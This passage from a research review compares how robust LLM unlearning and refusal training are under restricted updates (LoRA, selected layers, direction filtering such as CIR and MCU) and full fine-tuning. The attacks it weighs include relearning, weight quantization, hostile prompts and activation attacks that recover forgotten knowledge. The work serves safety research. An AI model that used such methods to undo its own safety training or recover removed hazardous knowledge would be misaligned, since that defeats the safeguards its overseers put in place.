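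Training only a few parameters can still move a model's weights a long way. In Mou and colleagues' refusal training, LoRA moved the weights of most layers further than full fine-tuning did. If distance determined how hard an update is to undo, those adapters should have been harder to undo. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that distance is not a sufficient guide in language models, and that how the forget and retain sets align is a better predictor.

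The same paper illustrates why restricted and full updates have to be tested with the same attacks. Some of its unlearned models seemed robust under a weak relearning attack but returned most of the forgotten content under a stronger one. In other settings, the attack either recovered nothing from any model or ruined them all, so the results gave no information about robustness. If one study reports that its adapters resisted relearning and another reports that full fine-tuning did not, the difference may come entirely from the attacks.

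### Rounding the weights

Quantization can also undo an update, and it requires no further training. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare full and low-rank unlearning on the same tasks.

When a group of weights is stored with N bits, the gap between permitted values is roughly the largest weight divided by 2^(N−1). If the largest weight is 0.8, the gap is 0.00625 at 8 bits and 0.1 at 4 bits. Full fine-tuning for unlearning usually takes very small steps to protect other abilities, so it spreads tiny changes over billions of weights. If a weight moves by 0.001 and its starting point is equally likely to be anywhere in a gap, it has a 16% chance of rounding to a new value at 8 bits and a 1% chance at 4 bits. Abitante and colleagues expected LoRA's changes to survive rounding better because LoRA works with much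 higher learning rates, which produce larger changes in the merged weights.

They tested Llama-2-7B on two collections, BOOKS (the Harry Potter novels) and NEWS (BBC articles). The forget loss was either gradient ascent (GA) or NPO. The retain loss was either gradient descent on the retain set (GDR) or a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model's outputs on that set (KLR). They merged each adapter into the model before rounding.

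The table gives scores on BOOKS before and after rounding the model's weights to 4 bits. Verbatim recall measures how closely the model continues passages from the novels, and factual recall measures how well it answers questions about them. Lower scores are better for both. Utility measures how well the model answers questions about the retain set.

| Method | Trained | Verbatim recall | Factual recall | Utility |
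| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | – | 99.70 → 94.78 | 47.12 → 36.35 | 69.56 → 51.05 |
| GA+GDR | All weights | 0.00 → 0.00 | 36.30 → 28.77 | 68.74 → 53.79 |
| GA+GDR | LoRA | 0.00 → 0.00 | 37.68 → 26.43 | 61.90 → 53.16 |
| GA+KLR | All weights | 0.00 → 0.00 | 34.62 → 23.64 | 62.14 → 44.13 |
| GA+KLR | LoRA | 0.00 → 0.14 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 62.19 → 50.30 |
| NPO+GDR | All weights | 54.61 → 41.18 | 33.39 → 25.64 | 60.09 → 50.17 |
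| NPO+GDR | LoRA | 22.67 → 20.30 | 36.63 → 36.64 | 59.65 → 58.10 |
| NPO+KLR | All weights | 51.39 → 38.65 | 31.16 → 26.00 | 60.25 → 48.50 |
| NPO+KLR | LoRA | 16.76 → 17.03 | 26.48 → 24.33 | 41.82 → 42.02 |

With NPO+GDR, rounding lowered the fully fine-tuned model's utility by 9.9 points and the LoRA model's by 1.6. With GA+GDR, the LoRA model's utility also fell less, but only because it started lower, and both models ended near 53.

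Rounding lowered the utility of even the original model, which had unlearned nothing, by 18.5 points, so these drops in utility are not evidence that rounding undid the unlearning. A return of the novels would show up in the recall scores, but rounding never raised those by more than 0.3 points, and with full fine-tuning they stayed at zero or fell. Since the forgotten text did not come back in either kind of model, the experiment mainly shows that LoRA can help preserve utility under rounding.

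This is less surprising than it seems from the 1% figure, because the few weights that do change jump by a whole gap, which in the example is 100 times the intended change. Rounding can therefore make an update much coarser while leaving its average effect roughly intact.

LoRA's effect on forgetting itself was mixed. It did best with GA+KLR, where it eliminated factual recall of the novels and left utility at about 62 before rounding, the same as full fine-tuning did. But on NEWS, NPO+GDR left verbatim recall at 46.39 with LoRA and 26.89 with full fine-tuning, compared with 56.85 in the original model. Abitante and colleagues also searched over ranks, learning rates and training lengths for LoRA settings that survived rounding, which may have favoured LoRA.

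### Training only selected layers

*Forgetting Only What Matters* reports stronger robustness from a different restriction. Its method, FOM-UL, ranks layers by the ratio of forget gradient to retain gradient, much as Wang and colleagues do. It trains the top few layers and adds more only if the model has not forgotten enough. On Llama-2-7B, it trains about 7 million of the 7 billion parameters.

The table compares it with three methods that update the whole model, on a set of TOFU questions with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. KLD is an objective based on KL divergence. Verbatim recall and utility range from 0 to 10, and the original model scored 5.80 on recall and 2.90 on utility. The last column is the percentage of hostile prompts that recovered a forgotten answer.

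| Method | Recall, full precision | Recall, 8 bits | Recall, 4 bits | Utility, full precision → 4 bits | Hostile prompts that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GA+GDR | 4.24 | 5.32 | 5.94 | 2.07 → 1.67 | 42.8% |
| NPO+GDR | 2.06 | 3.12 | 3.68 | 2.36 → 2.00 | 28.4% |
| KLD | 4.04 | 4.18 | 4.32 | 1.98 → 1.80 | 37.6% |
| FOM-UL | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.44 | 2.90 → 2.04 | 11.6% |

Here rounding did bring memorised text back, and gradient ascent ended with slightly higher recall than the original model. FOM-UL had the lowest recall at every precision, but its recall almost doubled at 4 bits, rising by 1.20. That increase was smaller than for gradient ascent (1.70) or NPO (1.62) but much larger than for KLD (0.28). Much of FOM-UL's advantage after rounding therefore comes from having forgotten more beforehand. Its advantage in utility nearly disappeared.

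Some direct evidence supports the proposed mechanism, in which concentrating the update makes more of the individual changes large enough to survive rounding. In FOM-UL's selected layers, 5.6% of the updated weights moved by at least half the gap between adjacent 4-bit values, compared with 0.7% for gradient ascent and 0.9% for NPO.

The result is clearer for the hostile prompts, which raised FOM-UL's recall by 0.54, compared with 0.68 to 1.04 for the three full-model methods. FOM-UL was therefore more resistant, and it also started from a lower score. Liu and colleagues also found that LUNE, their LoRA method, withstood hostile prompts better than full fine-tuning, although they attribute part of this to more varied training examples.

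Neither result shows how deep the unlearning went. Prompts can reveal knowledge the model can still express, but not knowledge that remains in the network and is blocked from its outputs, and *Forgetting Only What Matters* reports no retraining test. FOM-UL also uses a loss that the three full-model methods lack, which pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original ones. The robustness tests did not include a version that applied FOM-UL's losses to every layer, so they don't separate the effect of this loss from the effect of restricting updates.

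The paper reports the same four scores, with the same error ranges, for the original one-billion-parameter model on each of four datasets, including TOFU, BOOKS and NEWS. Such a coincidence is very unlikely, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on FOM-UL's exact figures until someone has reproduced them.

### Restrictions that make unlearning deeper

The strongest evidence that a restriction can deepen unlearning comes from Xiao and colleagues' main experiments, which use Deeb and Roger's test. Xiao and colleagues ran MLP Breaking and RMU with and without CIR, Sondej and Yang's method of removing common directions from each weight update. They added their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss, so training can lower the loss mainly by changing the minor components.

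Each cell gives accuracy on held-out questions after unlearning and then after retraining. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology and 68.4% on the years of events.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |
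| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU, CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 30.7 → 37.4 |
| RMU, CIR, MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 33.7 |

Without CIR, retraining restored nearly all the lost cybersecurity knowledge. With CIR, retraining restored far less of the knowledge that MLP Breaking had removed. MLP Breaking also did less damage with CIR. On the cybersecurity task, MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 65.0% with CIR and to 61.8% without it. CIR therefore improved both utility and the depth of unlearning, whereas sceptics expect a restriction to preserve utility by making unlearning shallower.

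CIR removes a few dozen directions from the update and leaves thousands available. A rank-16 LoRA adapter is much stricter by count, allowing only 16 directions, but it lets training choose the dominant ones and does nothing to steer the update away from changes that retraining easily reverses.

A control experiment supports this interpretation. Starting from MLP Breaking with CIR, Xiao and colleagues removed 32 directions from the activations used in the cybersecurity forget loss. Accuracy after retraining was 31.6% when they removed the dominant directions, 36.9% when they removed lower-ranked ones, and 37.6% when they removed random ones. Since they always removed 32, the difference came from which directions they chose. When accuracy before retraining was nearly equal, adding MCU still lowered accuracy after retraining from 38.9% to 32.6%.

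However, MCU had little effect without CIR. On cybersecurity, it lowered accuracy after retraining only from 55.8% to 52.0% with MLP Breaking, and from 54.6% to 53.9% with RMU. It was also not always the best addition to CIR. When combined with MLP Breaking and CIR, sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, did better than MCU on cybersecurity, with 28.5% accuracy after retraining, but worse on the other two datasets.

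The improvement also held under a stronger attack that targets the model's activations. Held-out cybersecurity accuracy rose to 58.6% in a model unlearned with gradient ascent, 35.8% with MLP Breaking and CIR, and 28.7% when MCU was added. The attack requires a copy of the original model, so anyone able to run it already has the knowledge, but it is useful for testing how deeply the unlearning removed that knowledge.

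Restricting the directions of an update can therefore make unlearning harder to undo. The evidence that restricting which layers are updated also helps is weaker, because the FOM-UL results don't include retraining and Guo and colleagues' block-by-block method needed a first stage that trained every weight. In Sondej and Yang's experiments with a circuit-breaker loss, the choice of layers hardly affected accuracy after further fine-tuning until they added CIR.

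None of these studies compares adapters with full fine-tuning for RR. The closest substitute is MLP Breaking, which also turns activations away from their original direction, but it acts on MLP outputs in many layers, while RR acts on the activations that leave layers 10 and 20. A direct comparison would train layers 0 to 20 of Llama-3 once with adapters and once with all their weights trainable, using the same rerouting and retain losses. It would then match the two models on how well they block harmful answers and retrain both in the same way.

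Deeb and Roger's test would need some adaptation to work for RR. The circuit breaker set consists of harmful requests and answers, and retraining on some of them could make a model more willing to answer the rest, even if it had lost the relevant knowledge. A fair comparison would need a forget set of independent facts, so that a correct answer to a held-out question could only come from knowledge that RR had left in the weights.
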